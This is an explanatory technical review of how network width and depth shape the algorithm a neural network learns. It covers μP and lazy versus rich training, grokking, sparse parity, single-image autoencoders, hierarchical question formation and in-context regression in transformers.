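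One natural choice is c = √N. The untrained neurons contribute with random signs, so their sum is about √N, and dividing by √N keeps the untrained network's output the same size at every width. But each neuron then has to change by only 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 neurons and 0.01 for 10,000. In the limit of infinite width, the output changes during training but the features do not.

With c = 1, each neuron has to change by 1 at every width, so the network keeps learning features as it gets wider. Gradient descent produces this change only if the learning rate grows in proportion to N, because each neuron's influence on the output, and so its gradient, shrinks as 1/N.

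If the weights hardly move, a straight-line approximation describes the network well:

output(w, x) ≈ output(w₀, x) + slope(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

where w₀ are the initial weights and the slope lists how much the output responds to a small change in each weight. The slopes depend on the input but not on the training data, so training can only choose how to combine a fixed set of features. This makes the network a kernel method, which predicts the answer for a new input by comparing it with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. The similarity of two inputs is the product of their slopes, known as the neural tangent kernel. Researchers call this kind of training lazy, and training that changes the features rich.

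The version with c = 1 is called mean-field scaling. Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended it to deep networks in 2021 as the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. According to *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), Yang and Hu found μP by searching for settings that preserve feature learning at infinite width. Early theory of infinitely wide networks covered only lazy ones, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says it is widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

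### Two solutions to one problem

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, studied a task on which the two limits give different solutions. The input is a list of D random numbers, and the target is

y = ½ (β·x)²

where β is a direction the network has to discover. In the version I use here, φ(h) = h + ½h² and every aᵢ is 1.

A lazy network of this kind is strongly biased toward linear functions. In its initial kernel, a linear function has strength 1/D and a quadratic one has strength 2/D². With D = 100, linear functions are 50 times as strong. The network therefore fits the training examples largely with a linear function, although the target has no linear part. It needs about D²/2 = 5,000 examples to get the quadratic part right.

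A network that learns features can instead turn its neurons' weights towards β, some in the opposite direction so that the linear parts cancel. This takes a number of examples roughly proportional to D instead of D². For dataset sizes between the two, a lazy network can fit all the training examples and fail on new ones, while a rich network with the same neurons and data learns the rule.

### Grokking as a late change of features

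Kumar and colleagues use this difference to explain grokking. They propose that the network first fits its training data with its initial features, which generalise badly, and only later changes its features and finds the rule. For this to happen, the initial features must suit the task poorly, the network must start out lazy, and there must be enough data to learn the rule but not so much that the network generalises as soon as it fits the training data.

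Kumar and colleagues tested this by changing the output scale and adjusting the learning rate so that early training ran at the same speed. On the quadratic task, a larger scale lengthened the delay between the fall in training error and the fall in test error, and a small scale removed it. The same change made grokking disappear in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. It also worked on images of handwritten digits, where earlier researchers had produced grokking by enlarging the initial weights, whereas Kumar and colleagues changed only the output scale.

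They also varied how well the initial features suited the task by using label patterns that are easy, intermediate or hard to learn with the initial kernel. The network generalised at once on the easy pattern, grokked on the intermediate one and never generalised on the hard one.

Kumar and colleagues trained an MLP with 100 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weights grew, which challenges the account by Varma and colleagues, in which weight decay favours the solution with smaller weights. Kumar and colleagues argue that large initial weights matter because they make a network lazy, and that this explains why earlier studies linked grokking to the size of the weights.

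Weight decay may still play a part in grokking. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses grokking as a fast phase that reaches the lazy solution and a slow phase that moves towards the rich one. It describes weight decay as able to trigger or speed up this move. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as unclear. Kumar and colleagues' account does not predict how many examples or training steps the change from lazy to rich needs, and they note that the effect of optimisers such as Adam, which adapt the step size for each weight, is poorly understood.

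If widening makes a network lazier, this account predicts a longer delay. The explanation based on a race between memorisation and generalisation times predicts the same for a different reason, so a delay that grows with width would not show which explanation is right. Changing the output scale at a fixed width would help distinguish them, because it changes the laziness without adding capacity to memorise.

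### What ordinary training does

Most large models use the standard parameterisation rather than either of the two limits. It shrinks the initial weights as the width n grows and applies one learning rate, tuned at each size, to the whole network. Theory predicts that training is stable only if the learning rate falls at least as fast as 1/n, and that the features then stop changing during training as n becomes very large. In practice, standard networks learn features, and their best learning rates usually fall more slowly, at around 1/√n. Going from width 256 to 4,096 would cut the learning rate to a sixteenth under the first rule but only to a quarter under the second.

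Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, traced the gap to the loss function. With squared error, an output that grows too large produces an even larger correction, and training diverges. Classifiers and language models use cross-entropy, which first converts the logits into probabilities, so the correction stays bounded however large the logits become.

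They proved for MLPs with plain gradient descent that this allows a learning rate proportional to 1/√n. The logits grow without limit as the network widens, but the hidden layers remain stable and learn features at a rate that does not depend on width. If the learning rate falls more slowly than 1/√n, the hidden layers become unstable too. Their experiments with MLPs and GPT-style transformers showed the same regime under cross-entropy but not under squared error.

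They also tested two rival explanations. One is that weight changes and incoming values become less aligned in real networks than the theory assumes, but the alignment hardly depended on width over about 2,000 batches of transformer training. The other is that an early spike in the error stabilises high learning rates, but this was not enough in a simplified linear model.

Even under the standard parameterisation, whether a wide network is lazy depends on the error measure and on how the learning rate was chosen.

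### How closely different widths agree

If a parameterisation keeps feature learning constant, networks of different widths should behave alike once they are wide enough. Vyas and colleagues tested this in 2023 with μP. They trained image classifiers (ResNet-18, a network with residual connections) and transformers, mostly on data that the networks saw only once. They used the widest network they trained to approximate the infinite-width limit.

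| Task | Network | Width that came close to the limit | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | ResNet-18 | 128 channels | One pass through the data |
| ImageNet (about 1 million photographs) | ResNet-18 | about 512 channels | Four passes, with randomly altered copies |
| Wikitext-103 (text with hidden words to fill in) | 4-layer transformer | about 4,000 | One pass through the data |

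These widths are realistic, since the largest GPT-3 model has a width of 12,288.

Networks of different widths agreed in more than their loss curves, which record the error during training. The logit for the correct answer on individual test inputs converged as the networks got wider, and the average difference from the widest network shrank steadily. The distributions of neuron inputs changed shape during training but ended up nearly the same at different widths, as did the transformers' attention patterns. On CIFAR-5m, even the early jumps in the error from one batch to the next matched across widths.

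This is good evidence that widening a network under μP does not greatly change what it learns on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that the networks learn the same algorithm, because nobody had identified the algorithm at any width. The matching attention patterns and similar features make a completely different algorithm unlikely, but a small component of it could still differ.

Vyas and colleagues compared two parameterisations, μP and the lazy scaling, on a four-layer image network, using settings that made them identical at width 128. Wider networks learned more slowly and did worse under the lazy scaling, but learned slightly faster under μP.

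The agreement broke down in three situations:

- **Long training on hard tasks.** On ImageNet and text, the narrower networks gradually fell behind, so the width needed to match the limit grew with training time. On these two tasks, the training loss followed C × N^(−β) + D, with a different β for each. Theories of small corrections to the infinite limit predict that β is always 1, but the measured values were clearly different from 1.
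- **Random starts.** Narrow networks vary more from one start to another, and averaging several of them removes this variation. But the average of many narrow networks was still worse than one wide network, so narrow networks also have a systematic error.
- **Repeated data.** When networks went through 200,000 images many times, their training errors did not converge with width, although their test errors did. With half of the labels replaced by noise, some averages of narrower networks beat those of wider ones.

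The third situation matters most for grokking experiments, which train networks on a small dataset for thousands of epochs. We can't assume that μP keeps width from affecting the results there.

Vyas and colleagues also warn that their result holds for a fixed training time and may fail if training time and width grow together. Later theoretical work has confirmed parts of this picture. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) proves that the loss of a shallow linear network converges to its infinite-width value for any fixed number of steps. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) proves that infinitely wide networks and networks of polynomial width can learn the same targets from a polynomial number of examples. That result applies to networks with a probability distribution over their weights, not to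 networks trained by gradient descent.

### When more neurons help find the rule

In sparse parity, extra width makes a network more likely to find the rule. The label depends on only k of the n input bits, and flipping any one of those k always flips the label. The network is trained on random inputs and has to learn which bits matter. The parity task in the earlier section used every bit, so the network didn't have to find the relevant ones.

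The search is hard because knowing the positions of only some of the relevant switches doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on. If k = 3, all three are needed, and 200 switches have 1,313,400 possible sets of three. The number of examples that a kernel method with fixed features needs grows as nᵏ, however wide the network is.

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, proved a limit on how well gradient descent with noisy gradients can do. Up to logarithmic factors, for at least one set of switches,

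chance of success ≤ 2 × parameters × training steps × examples / (number of possible sets)

In the formula, the resources are interchangeable, so a larger network can make up for fewer examples or a shorter run. However, the formula is too loose to predict where real networks fail. Even the narrowest networks in the experiments, with 10 neurons, were far above the limit when trained for the full 100,000 steps.

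Their explanation for the benefit of width is that some neurons start out lucky. Suppose each neuron starts with a connection to s randomly chosen switches. The chance that these include all k relevant ones is about (s/n)ᵏ. In such a neuron, the first gradient is slightly different for relevant and irrelevant switches. The fewer switches the neuron is connected to, the fewer examples it takes to detect this difference. The theorem requires

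width ∝ (n/s)ᵏ and examples ∝ n² × log n × (s/k)ᵏ⁻¹

When four of 200 switches are relevant and each neuron is connected to 100 switches at random, about 1 in 16 neurons is connected to all four relevant ones. With only 20 connections per neuron, the fraction falls to about 1 in 10,000, so the network needs 625 times as many neurons, but it can learn from 1/125 as many examples. A wider network searches more combinations of switches in parallel, and training then strengthens the neurons that started with a useful combination.

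They tested this with about 200,000 training runs on networks with one hidden layer. The networks had 10 to 100,000 neurons and trained on 100 to 1,000,000 examples. Each example had 50 to 300 switches, three or four of which mattered. They trained 50 networks for each combination and counted a run as successful if its test error fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps.

Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and took fewer steps. Some succeeded with far fewer than nᵏ examples, which fixed features could not do. Near the smallest workable dataset, the networks took much longer to learn and often grokked. Some networks succeeded with a small dataset, failed with a larger one and succeeded again with a very large one. This pattern disappeared at larger widths, and the dataset sizes at which it occurred depended on weight decay. Ordinary random starting weights gave similar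 results to sparse ones, though sparse ones worked better.

The best evidence for lucky neurons comes from a smaller experiment at a fixed width. Edelman and colleagues trained a network with 100 neurons on 50 switches, five of them relevant. They then kept only the five neurons with the largest weights, reset them to their starting weights and trained them alone. This small network learned quickly, but it usually did not when the same five neurons were given new random weights instead.

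The effect of width in the main experiment is less certain. Every network used the learning rate that had worked fastest at width 10,000 on one version of the task, and some of the narrow networks might have done better with a different rate. The five-neuron experiment avoids this problem, but it tested only one width and used fresh examples throughout.

Wide networks also did better on 16 real tabular datasets, especially when training data was scarce. Edelman and colleagues call these results preliminary.

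### What a size sweep has to control

The learning rate is the first thing to check when comparing widths. *LpWM* (2026), a study of models that learn to predict their surroundings, points out that using a single learning rate can mix up the effects of optimisation with differences in what the networks learned. It uses μP, which usually kept the best learning rate roughly constant across widths. The alternative is to retune at every width, but tuning selects the learning rate with the lowest error, which may not be the one that leaves the algorithm unchanged. It is safer to record the learned algorithm at several learning rates per width.

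μP does not set the output scale. *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) notes that this scale controls how strongly the network learns features, so it must stay the same throughout the sweep. The narrowest network must also be wide enough for μP to apply. In *Extending μP* (2026), the best learning rate for a Llama 2 model was stable from a width of 128 upward, but in some other set-ups the features became stable only at larger widths.

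Sweeps over depth need separate tuning. *Extending μP* also tested a rule for carrying the learning rate over to deeper networks. It worked for AdamW and Sophia, but with three other optimisers the best learning rate went up and down as depth increased.

Experimenters also need to keep training length, the amount of data and weight decay the same at every width, or vary them separately. If a wider network mainly has a better chance of a lucky start, as in sparse parity, they should compare the share of runs that find the rule at each width.

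When widening a network changes the algorithm it learns, two further experiments can show why. The first varies the output scale at a fixed width. If this causes the same change, width probably acted by altering how far the features move during training. The second widens the network under μP with a fixed output scale. If the algorithm still changes, the number of neurons is a better explanation. In modular addition, these experiments could test whether the boundary between the Clock and Pizza algorithms comes from the size of the MLP block or from how the wider networks were trained.

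## Which of two rules a deeper network extends to new inputs

Unlike the Clock and Pizza algorithms, the pairs of rules in two other experiments agree on all the training data but disagree on new inputs, so it is easy to test which rule a network learned. One experiment trains networks on a single image, and the other trains them to turn English statements into questions. In both, depth affects which rule the network follows.

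### Copying the input or always returning the same image

In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks to reproduce one image, a handwritten 7 of 28 × 28 pixels. A network can fit this training set perfectly with either of two simple rules. It can copy its input, which is the generalising solution, or always return the 7, which is the memorising one. The two rules give different outputs for almost any new image. The researchers constructed weights that make each type of network copy its input, so all of them could represent the generalising solution.

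They compared fully connected networks with convolutional networks. In a fully connected network, each neuron takes every value in the layer below as input. A convolutional layer holds several grids of values, called channels, and computes each value from a small square of the layer below, using the same weights at every position. The number of channels corresponds to width, and the size of the square is the kernel size. The fully connected networks had 2,048 neurons per hidden layer, and the convolutional networks had 128 channels and 5 × 5 kernels.

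| Network | Depth | Output for a new image |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 or 2 layers | Mostly noise, with traces of the 7 if the image resembles it |
| Fully connected | 3 hidden layers | Leans towards the 7 |
| Fully connected | 9 hidden layers | The 7 |
| Convolutional | Up to 5 layers | A close copy, with some errors at the edges |
| Convolutional | 14 layers | Roughly the outlines of the input |
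| Convolutional | 20 layers | The 7 |

The change in the convolutional networks was gradual, and according to the paper's abstract, networks of up to 10 layers can generalise. As depth increased, the behaviours appeared in the same order in repeated runs and with other digits and small colour photographs.

The fully connected networks never learned to copy at any depth. For a single layer, Zhang and colleagues derived why:

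output = (part of the input that lies along the training image) + R × (rest of the input)

where R is a random matrix that comes from the initial weights. Gradient descent on one image changes only how the layer responds along that image. If a new image has nothing in common with the 7, the output is pure noise. In a deeper network, training also changes the later layers, which act on every input, so the response to unfamiliar images changes too. The researchers saw this in a two-layer network, which gave noise when they trained only its first layer and leaned towards the 7 when they trained both.

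Depth had a similar effect in fully connected networks with no nonlinear function between the layers. A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, but the deeper stacks still leaned towards the 7. So depth can change which solution training finds without changing which solutions are available. Adding neurons had less effect. A linear network with three hidden layers of 784 neurons was further from the single-layer behaviour than one with a single hidden layer of 2,048, even though it has fewer weights (2.5 million compared with 3.2 million).

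Similarly, Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* that convolutional networks trained to reproduce their input need depth to memorise training images, and gave experimental evidence that depth is enough. They also showed that deep fully connected networks map an input near a training image to an output even closer to it, so repeatedly feeding the output back in leads to the training image.

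### Channels and kernel size

In principle, two channels are enough to copy a greyscale image. Five-layer networks with three channels reproduced the 7 but often lost the centre of new images. Zhang and colleagues suspect that unlucky random starting weights have more influence when there are so few channels. Five-layer networks with 1,024 channels still copied their input, but 20-layer networks always returned the 7, even with 1,024 channels.

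Parameter count does not predict which rule a network learns. The five-layer network with 1,024 channels has about 79 million weights and copies its input, while the 20-layer network with 128 channels has about 7 million and memorises.

At five layers and 128 channels, larger kernels gave blurrier copies, and kernels large enough to cover the whole image pushed the network towards always returning the 7. A bound proved for one-layer networks suggests why. The training image contains 784 patches, one around each pixel, and each patch gives the network a target value for the pixel at its centre. These patches can determine all 25 weights of a 5 × 5 kernel if they differ enough from one another, but there are too few of them to determine all 841 weights of a 29 × 29 kernel. Smaller training images, which contain fewer patches, also pushed networks of a given depth towards returning the 7.

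### Why the deep convolutional networks memorise

Always returning a 7 is difficult for a convolutional network because it applies the same weights at every position, without direct information about where each position is in the image. The 20-layer network seems to use the blank padding around the image to determine position, and to build the digit inwards from the edges over its last several layers. On larger images, the strokes appeared at fixed positions relative to the corners.

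One possible reason is that the later layers receive little information about the input at the start of training. Random convolutional layers blur an image, and in an untrained 20-layer network a simple classifier could no longer recognise digits from the values after the sixth layer. Training restored the lost information in shallower networks but restored very little at 20 layers, where the upper layers learned to draw the 7 without it.

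Vanishing gradients are another possible explanation. The correction that training sends backwards can shrink at each layer until the early layers hardly learn. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each layer's weights moved during training. The early layers moved less in deep networks, but in the convolutional networks they did move. The outputs of fully connected networks with three hidden layers already leaned towards the 7, though their gradients were not vanishing. Even the deepest convolutional network learned to copy when trained on 60,000 digits. But always returning one image doesn't fit that training set, so this result shows only that deep networks can learn to copy, not that they favour copying when both rules fit the data.

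Fully connected networks with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, strongly tended to copy their inputs, although the copies became noisier with depth. This fits the explanation based on lost information. The optimiser and initial weights also changed the outputs considerably, so the exact depths in the table apply only to this set-up.

### Two rules for forming a question

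English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "can", to the front. When the statement has only one auxiliary, it is clear which one to move. Take a statement with two:

*The dog does chase the cats that do sleep.*

The question is *Does the dog chase the cats that do sleep?* Two rules produce it. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Now take:

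*The dog that doesn't bark does swim.*

The first auxiliary is "doesn't", which belongs to the clause about barking, so the linear rule gives *Doesn't the dog that bark does swim?* The hierarchical rule gives *Does the dog that doesn't bark swim?* Applying the hierarchical rule requires knowing which words form the subject.

Linguists have long used this example to discuss how children learn grammar from limited evidence, and it is also a good test of which rule a network has learned. In the standard dataset, both rules agree on every training question, and the test uses statements like the second one. A network that follows the linear rule gets 100% on ordinary held-out questions and 0% on the test, where researchers score the first word of the question. In half of the 100,000 training examples, the network has to repeat a statement instead of turning it into a question. Some of these statements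 contain a clause inside the subject, so the network sees such statements during training but never their questions.

A related task is to put a past-tense sentence into the present. In *The dog near the cats barked*, the verb should become *barks*, to agree with "dog", but a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun will write *bark*. In training, the two nouns are always both singular or both plural, so either rule gives the right verb.

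### The late rise and the inverted U

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that transformers learn the hierarchical rule if trained long enough, although earlier studies had concluded that they do not. The researchers trained transformers of width 512 from scratch for 300,000 steps, with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 layers and 10 random starts at each depth. They also trained networks on nested brackets for 400,000 steps.

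The networks soon became nearly perfect on ordinary held-out examples, and the training loss on question formation was flat after about 10,000 steps. Accuracy on the hierarchical test rose much later. Between the point where earlier studies would have stopped and the end of training, average accuracy at the best depth rose from under 40% to just under 90% on question formation, and from under 50% to just under 80% on tense inflection. Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking. Unlike grokking on arithmetic, it is a change from one rule to another.

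On both question formation and tense inflection, the number of networks (out of 10 at each depth) that ever passed 80% on the hierarchical test first rose and then fell as depth increased. Very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never passed, while most networks of intermediate depth did. Later studies that copied these settings used 6 layers for question formation and 4 for tense inflection.

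Ten networks per depth are enough to distinguish "almost none" from "most", but not to locate the peak precisely. If half of all networks at some depth would pass, a sample of 10 could easily contain anywhere from 2 to 8 that do. Because the width was fixed, parameter count also increased with depth, from about 6 million in the 2-layer networks to about 31 million in the 10-layer ones.

### How tree-like is the computation?

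Murty and colleagues looked for an internal property that would identify the best depth. One candidate was how closely the network's computation follows a tree, in which words combine into phrases and phrases into sentences. If a network computes this way, its representation of "the dog that doesn't bark" should depend mainly on the words in that phrase, not on the rest of the sentence.

To measure this, they compared the vector (list of numbers) that the network computes for a phrase inside its sentence with the vector for the phrase without that context. For any way of dividing a sentence into a tree of phrases,

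mismatch = sum over all phrases in the tree of distance(vector in context, vector without context)

They then searched for the tree with the smallest mismatch and calculated

tree score = average over sentences of (average mismatch of random trees − mismatch of the best tree)

A high score means one particular tree describes the computation much better than a random tree does. The score uses only training sentences, so it doesn't need examples that reveal the right rule.

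On both tasks, the paper compared the shallowest network, the network with the best depth and the deepest network for which at least one run had succeeded. The best depth had the highest tree score. Weight size and attention sparsity, meaning how strongly attention concentrates on a few positions, did not peak at this intermediate depth, although the paper is inconsistent about how they varied. Its introduction says they increase with depth, but its results section says the shallow networks had the largest weights and the sparsest attention.

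This is modest evidence, because a score that ranked three depths at random would pick the best one on both tasks one time in nine. The tree score also improved during training at every depth. Even networks that failed the test had trees close to the correct grammatical ones, but their computation followed those trees less closely. The experiment does not show whether a more tree-like computation causes the network to choose the hierarchical rule or only accompanies that choice.

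### Objective or depth?

Murty and colleagues suggested that earlier studies failed because they stopped training too soon and used networks that were too shallow (1 to 3 layers) or too deep (12 layers). Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found a more important difference. The earlier studies trained networks to predict only the question, given the statement, while Murty and colleagues trained theirs as language models, which predict every word, including those in the statement.

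Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, all with long training. Only the language modelling objective reliably led to the hierarchical rule, averaging about 75% on question formation over five random starts. For the other four objectives, they varied the depth (2 to 16 layers), width (64 to 1,024) and number of attention heads (2 to 32) one at a time, and no setting reached that average. Short training and unsuitable depth therefore don't fully explain why the earlier studies failed.

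The closest result came from a network that processed the text like a language model but was trained only on the words of the question. It did best with 12 layers, where five networks averaged 60% and three of them scored 100%. Later studies used half that depth for language modelling on this task, so the best depth may depend on the training objective.

They also found a weakness in the tense test. The subject is always the first noun in its sentences, so a network can pass by making the verb agree with the first noun, without any knowledge of phrases. Networks that predicted only the output sentence did well on this test but had low tree scores, so they probably had not learned the hierarchical rule. The language models' tree scores kept rising, so this problem is less likely to explain Murty and colleagues' results.

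Why would predicting every word favour the hierarchical rule? Ahuja and colleagues suggest that it gives the simplest description of whole sentences, even though moving the first auxiliary is simpler as an isolated instruction. They tested this on a smaller task, choosing the right verb form, by writing a hierarchical and a linear grammar and scoring each by

log score = log probability of the grammar + log probability of the data under the grammar

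where larger grammars have lower probability. On data with 120 sentence patterns, the linear grammar fitted slightly better (−616 against −639), but it was much more complex (−619 against −367), so the hierarchical grammar won by −1,006 to −1,235. With only 12 patterns, a trivial grammar that lets any type of word follow any other beat both. Transformers trained on the 120 patterns learned the hierarchical rule, and those trained on the 12 patterns showed no preference. Changing the depth made no difference in the second case, in which they tried 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 layers.

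Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that the match between grammars and networks is a correlation on one task. Their explanation also doesn't account for why networks learn the hierarchical rule late, or why they fail to learn it from some random initializations.

Ahuja and colleagues found evidence that both rules can exist in the same network. They searched for sets of attention heads that would follow one rule if the other heads were switched off. In six-layer networks trained on question formation, a set that followed the linear rule appeared at about step 6,000. A set that followed the hierarchical rule appeared at about step 9,000, when the whole network still scored only 5% on the hierarchical test. Both sets remained for most of training. The researchers found no such sets in untrained networks. When they added 10,000 training examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, they could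 no longer find the linear heads. Depth might therefore influence which of two coexisting rules controls the output, but they did not repeat this analysis at different depths or explain why deeper networks failed.

### What the training sentences contribute

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the architecture and objective fixed and changed the training sentences. They used 50 random starts for each dataset, with 6 layers for question formation and 4 for tense inflection. The sentences that mattered were the statements that the network only has to repeat. All 50 networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule when none of these statements had a clause inside the subject (like *that doesn't bark* in *The dog that doesn't bark does swim*), but the networks strongly favoured the rule when all of them did.

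Small changes in the mixture had large effects. The hierarchical rule became much less likely when simpler statements replaced 1% of those with a clause inside the subject. When 99% of the statements were simpler, the networks consistently followed the linear rule and scored 0% on the test. When all of them were simpler, the networks scored about 25%, the same as guessing among the four auxiliaries.

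The variety of sentence structures among the repeated statements also mattered. With fewer than 5 structures, the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had seen. With 5 to 20, their accuracy on the test rose and fell during training, and the final results varied widely between random starts. With 50 or more, they learned the rule in general.

On the original data, Qin and colleagues reproduced the late rise. When the training loss levelled off, every network scored 0% on the hierarchical test, the score the linear rule would give, and accuracy rose only afterwards. For many networks, accuracy swung widely during the rise. Murty and colleagues counted any network that ever passed 80%, even if it soon fell back, so the inverted U may partly reflect how unstable the networks are at each depth.

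Qin and colleagues, who revised their paper in 2025, did not vary depth. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the depth sweep in 2025 or 2026, so the main evidence for the inverted U is still the original 10 networks per depth.

*How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) found that, in transformers pretrained on large collections of natural text, depth mattered more for hierarchical generalisation than width or the other parts of the architecture. The models needed orders of magnitude more text to acquire a preference for hierarchical rules from Wikipedia or the web than from simple language, such as speech to children. Because these models were pretrained and had a separate encoder and decoder, the result does not test whether small language models trained from scratch generalise best at an intermediate depth.

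### Explanations for a best intermediate depth

**Poor optimisation.** Very deep networks can be hard to train, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* suggests that the stability of training explains its uneven results across depths on modular addition. Murty and colleagues tested the simplest version of this explanation, that some networks fail because they don't fit their training data, on question formation. Networks of all depths reached about the same training loss, which rules this version out for that task. The learning rate might still affect which rule a network learns. They tried three learning rates, and the highest worked best in all experiments, so an even higher one might have changed the result at some depths.

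The switch between rules comes late in training, so a network that needs 500,000 steps to switch counts as a failure if training stops at 300,000. The 8- or 10-layer networks might just be slower. Longer training would show whether they catch up, but Murty and colleagues do not report such runs.

Two-layer networks may have too few layers to learn the hierarchical rule, as in the state-tracking tasks, but nobody has proved this for question formation. The rule may need several dependent steps, such as finding where the subject ends and then finding the auxiliary that follows it. Adding training examples that only the hierarchical rule fits would test this explanation. With such examples, Ahuja and colleagues' networks learned the rule perfectly within a few thousand steps. If two-layer networks did too, they would be able to learn the rule, and their failure on the original data would mean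 that training favored a different one. The same experiment on 10-layer networks would test whether they can learn the rule.

The effect of depth may come partly from having too many parameters, because capacity grew with depth in the sweep. On arithmetic tasks, extra capacity speeds up memorising more than learning the rule, and something similar could help a large network keep a solution that already fits the training data. Varying the width at a fixed depth would separate the two effects, but Ahuja and colleagues varied the width only for the objectives that failed to produce the hierarchical rule.

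Loss of the input is a less plausible explanation here than for the 20-layer convolutional networks, because a transformer's residual stream carries the original embedding through every layer. The deep transformers also answered ordinary questions correctly, so they did not ignore their input.

The best depth might depend on the mixture of sentences in the training data, since replacing 1% of the repeated statements with simpler ones made networks much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. Murty and colleagues used one mixture per task and did not vary the amount of training data. Repeating their sweep with several mixtures and 50 random starts per depth, and recording accuracy throughout training, would show whether the best depth stays the same.

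## The regression method a transformer runs on its prompt

Depth also affects how a transformer learns from the examples in its prompt. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on small regression problems and found that shallow and deep networks gave answers that matched different textbook methods.

Each training sequence contains pairs x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. Every x is a list of d random numbers. Within a sequence, every y follows the same linear rule, y = w·x, where w is a list of d coefficients. The rule changes between sequences, so memorising the rules from training doesn't help. At each x, the network has to predict y from the earlier pairs. Its weights stay fixed as it reads the sequence, so it has to do any fitting of coefficients in its activations.

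### Three ways to fit the coefficients

Least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the pairs. If there are fewer pairs than coefficients, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the standard version picks the set with the smallest sum of squares.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large coefficients. It minimises

sum of (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ × (sum of squared coefficients)

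where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is least squares.

Gradient descent starts from a guess, here zero, and improves it in steps:

new w = w − η × sum of (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

where η is the step size. This is the gradient of half the squared error. Akyürek and colleagues leave out the half, so the same step has half the step size in their notation.

A transformer's answer to a query is evidence about which regression method it uses, because different methods can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the prompt contains one pair, x = 1 and y = 2, and the query is x = 3. Least squares finds w = 2 and predicts 6. Ridge regression with λ = 1 minimises (w − 2)² + w², which gives w = 1 and a prediction of 3. One gradient step of size 0.1 on ½(w − 2)², starting from w = 0, gives w = 0.2 and a prediction of 0.6.

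A single answer is weak evidence, because ridge regression with λ = 9 also predicts 0.6. With more than one input dimension, the methods are easier to tell apart. Take two uncorrelated input directions, and let s be the sum of squared inputs along a direction. Each method multiplies the least-squares coefficient by a factor that depends on s:

| Method | Factor | s = 1 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
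| Least squares | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge, λ = 9 | s / (s + λ) | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| One gradient step, η = 0.1 | ηs | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Ten gradient steps, η = 0.1 | 1 − (1 − ηs)¹⁰ | 0.65 | 0.99 |

Ridge regression and the single step agree in the first direction but not in the second.

### What changed with depth and width

Akyürek and colleagues compared each network with each method by

squared prediction difference = average of (network's prediction − method's prediction)²

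over random prompts and queries. In the one-pair example, this is 9 between least squares and ridge regression.

The best network had 16 layers and width 512. On data without noise, it agreed with least squares to within 0.01 (after scaling for the number of dimensions) for almost any number of pairs. On data with noise in the y values, it matched ridge regression, with λ equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the coefficients. This is the best possible predictor for such data, and it approaches least squares as the noise goes to zero.

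They then varied the depth, using data without noise and prompts with fewer pairs than coefficients. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, networks with two to four layers to ridge regression, and networks with eight or more layers to least squares. A gradient step matched the one-layer networks better than the other methods they compared, but they say it was not a good approximation in absolute terms.

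Ridge regression with a positive penalty is the wrong method for noiseless data, so the networks with two to four layers were using a worse method than the deep ones, though still a recognisable one. The boundaries are approximate because the paper lists depths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16. The best width and number of attention heads were also chosen separately at each depth, so the networks compared may have differed in width too.

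Width had a similar effect. Networks came close to ridge regression from a width of about 16 on 8-dimensional problems and about 32 on 16-dimensional ones. Since 16 was the smallest width tested, the threshold for 8-dimensional problems could be lower. The paper's hand-built network for ridge regression needs a width that grows with the square of the problem's dimension, so the trained networks needed less width than that design.

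### Layers as optimisation steps

Attention is well suited to gradient descent. After one step from zero, the prediction for a query is

η × sum of yᵢ × (xᵢ · x_query)

To compute this, the query position compares its x with every earlier xᵢ and sums the yᵢ, weighted by the match scores. The positions that hold the examples can predict their own yᵢ in the same way and keep only the errors. The next layer repeats the operation on those errors.

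In the one-pair example, the first layer moves the prediction for the query to 0.6 and leaves an error of 1.8 on the pair. The second layer raises the prediction by 0.1 × 1.8 × 3 = 0.54, to 1.14. After seven layers the prediction is 3.13, close to ridge regression with λ = 1, and after 50 it is 5.97, close to least squares. The three phases could therefore be one procedure that stops earlier in shallower networks.

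The reference methods in the experiments included one gradient step on all the pairs and one pass through the pairs one at a time, but not several steps on all the pairs. We therefore don't know whether a few gradient steps would have described the networks with two to four layers better than ridge regression did. At eight or more layers, the outputs can't show whether a network takes many gradient steps or uses a direct formula for least squares, because both lead to the same answer.

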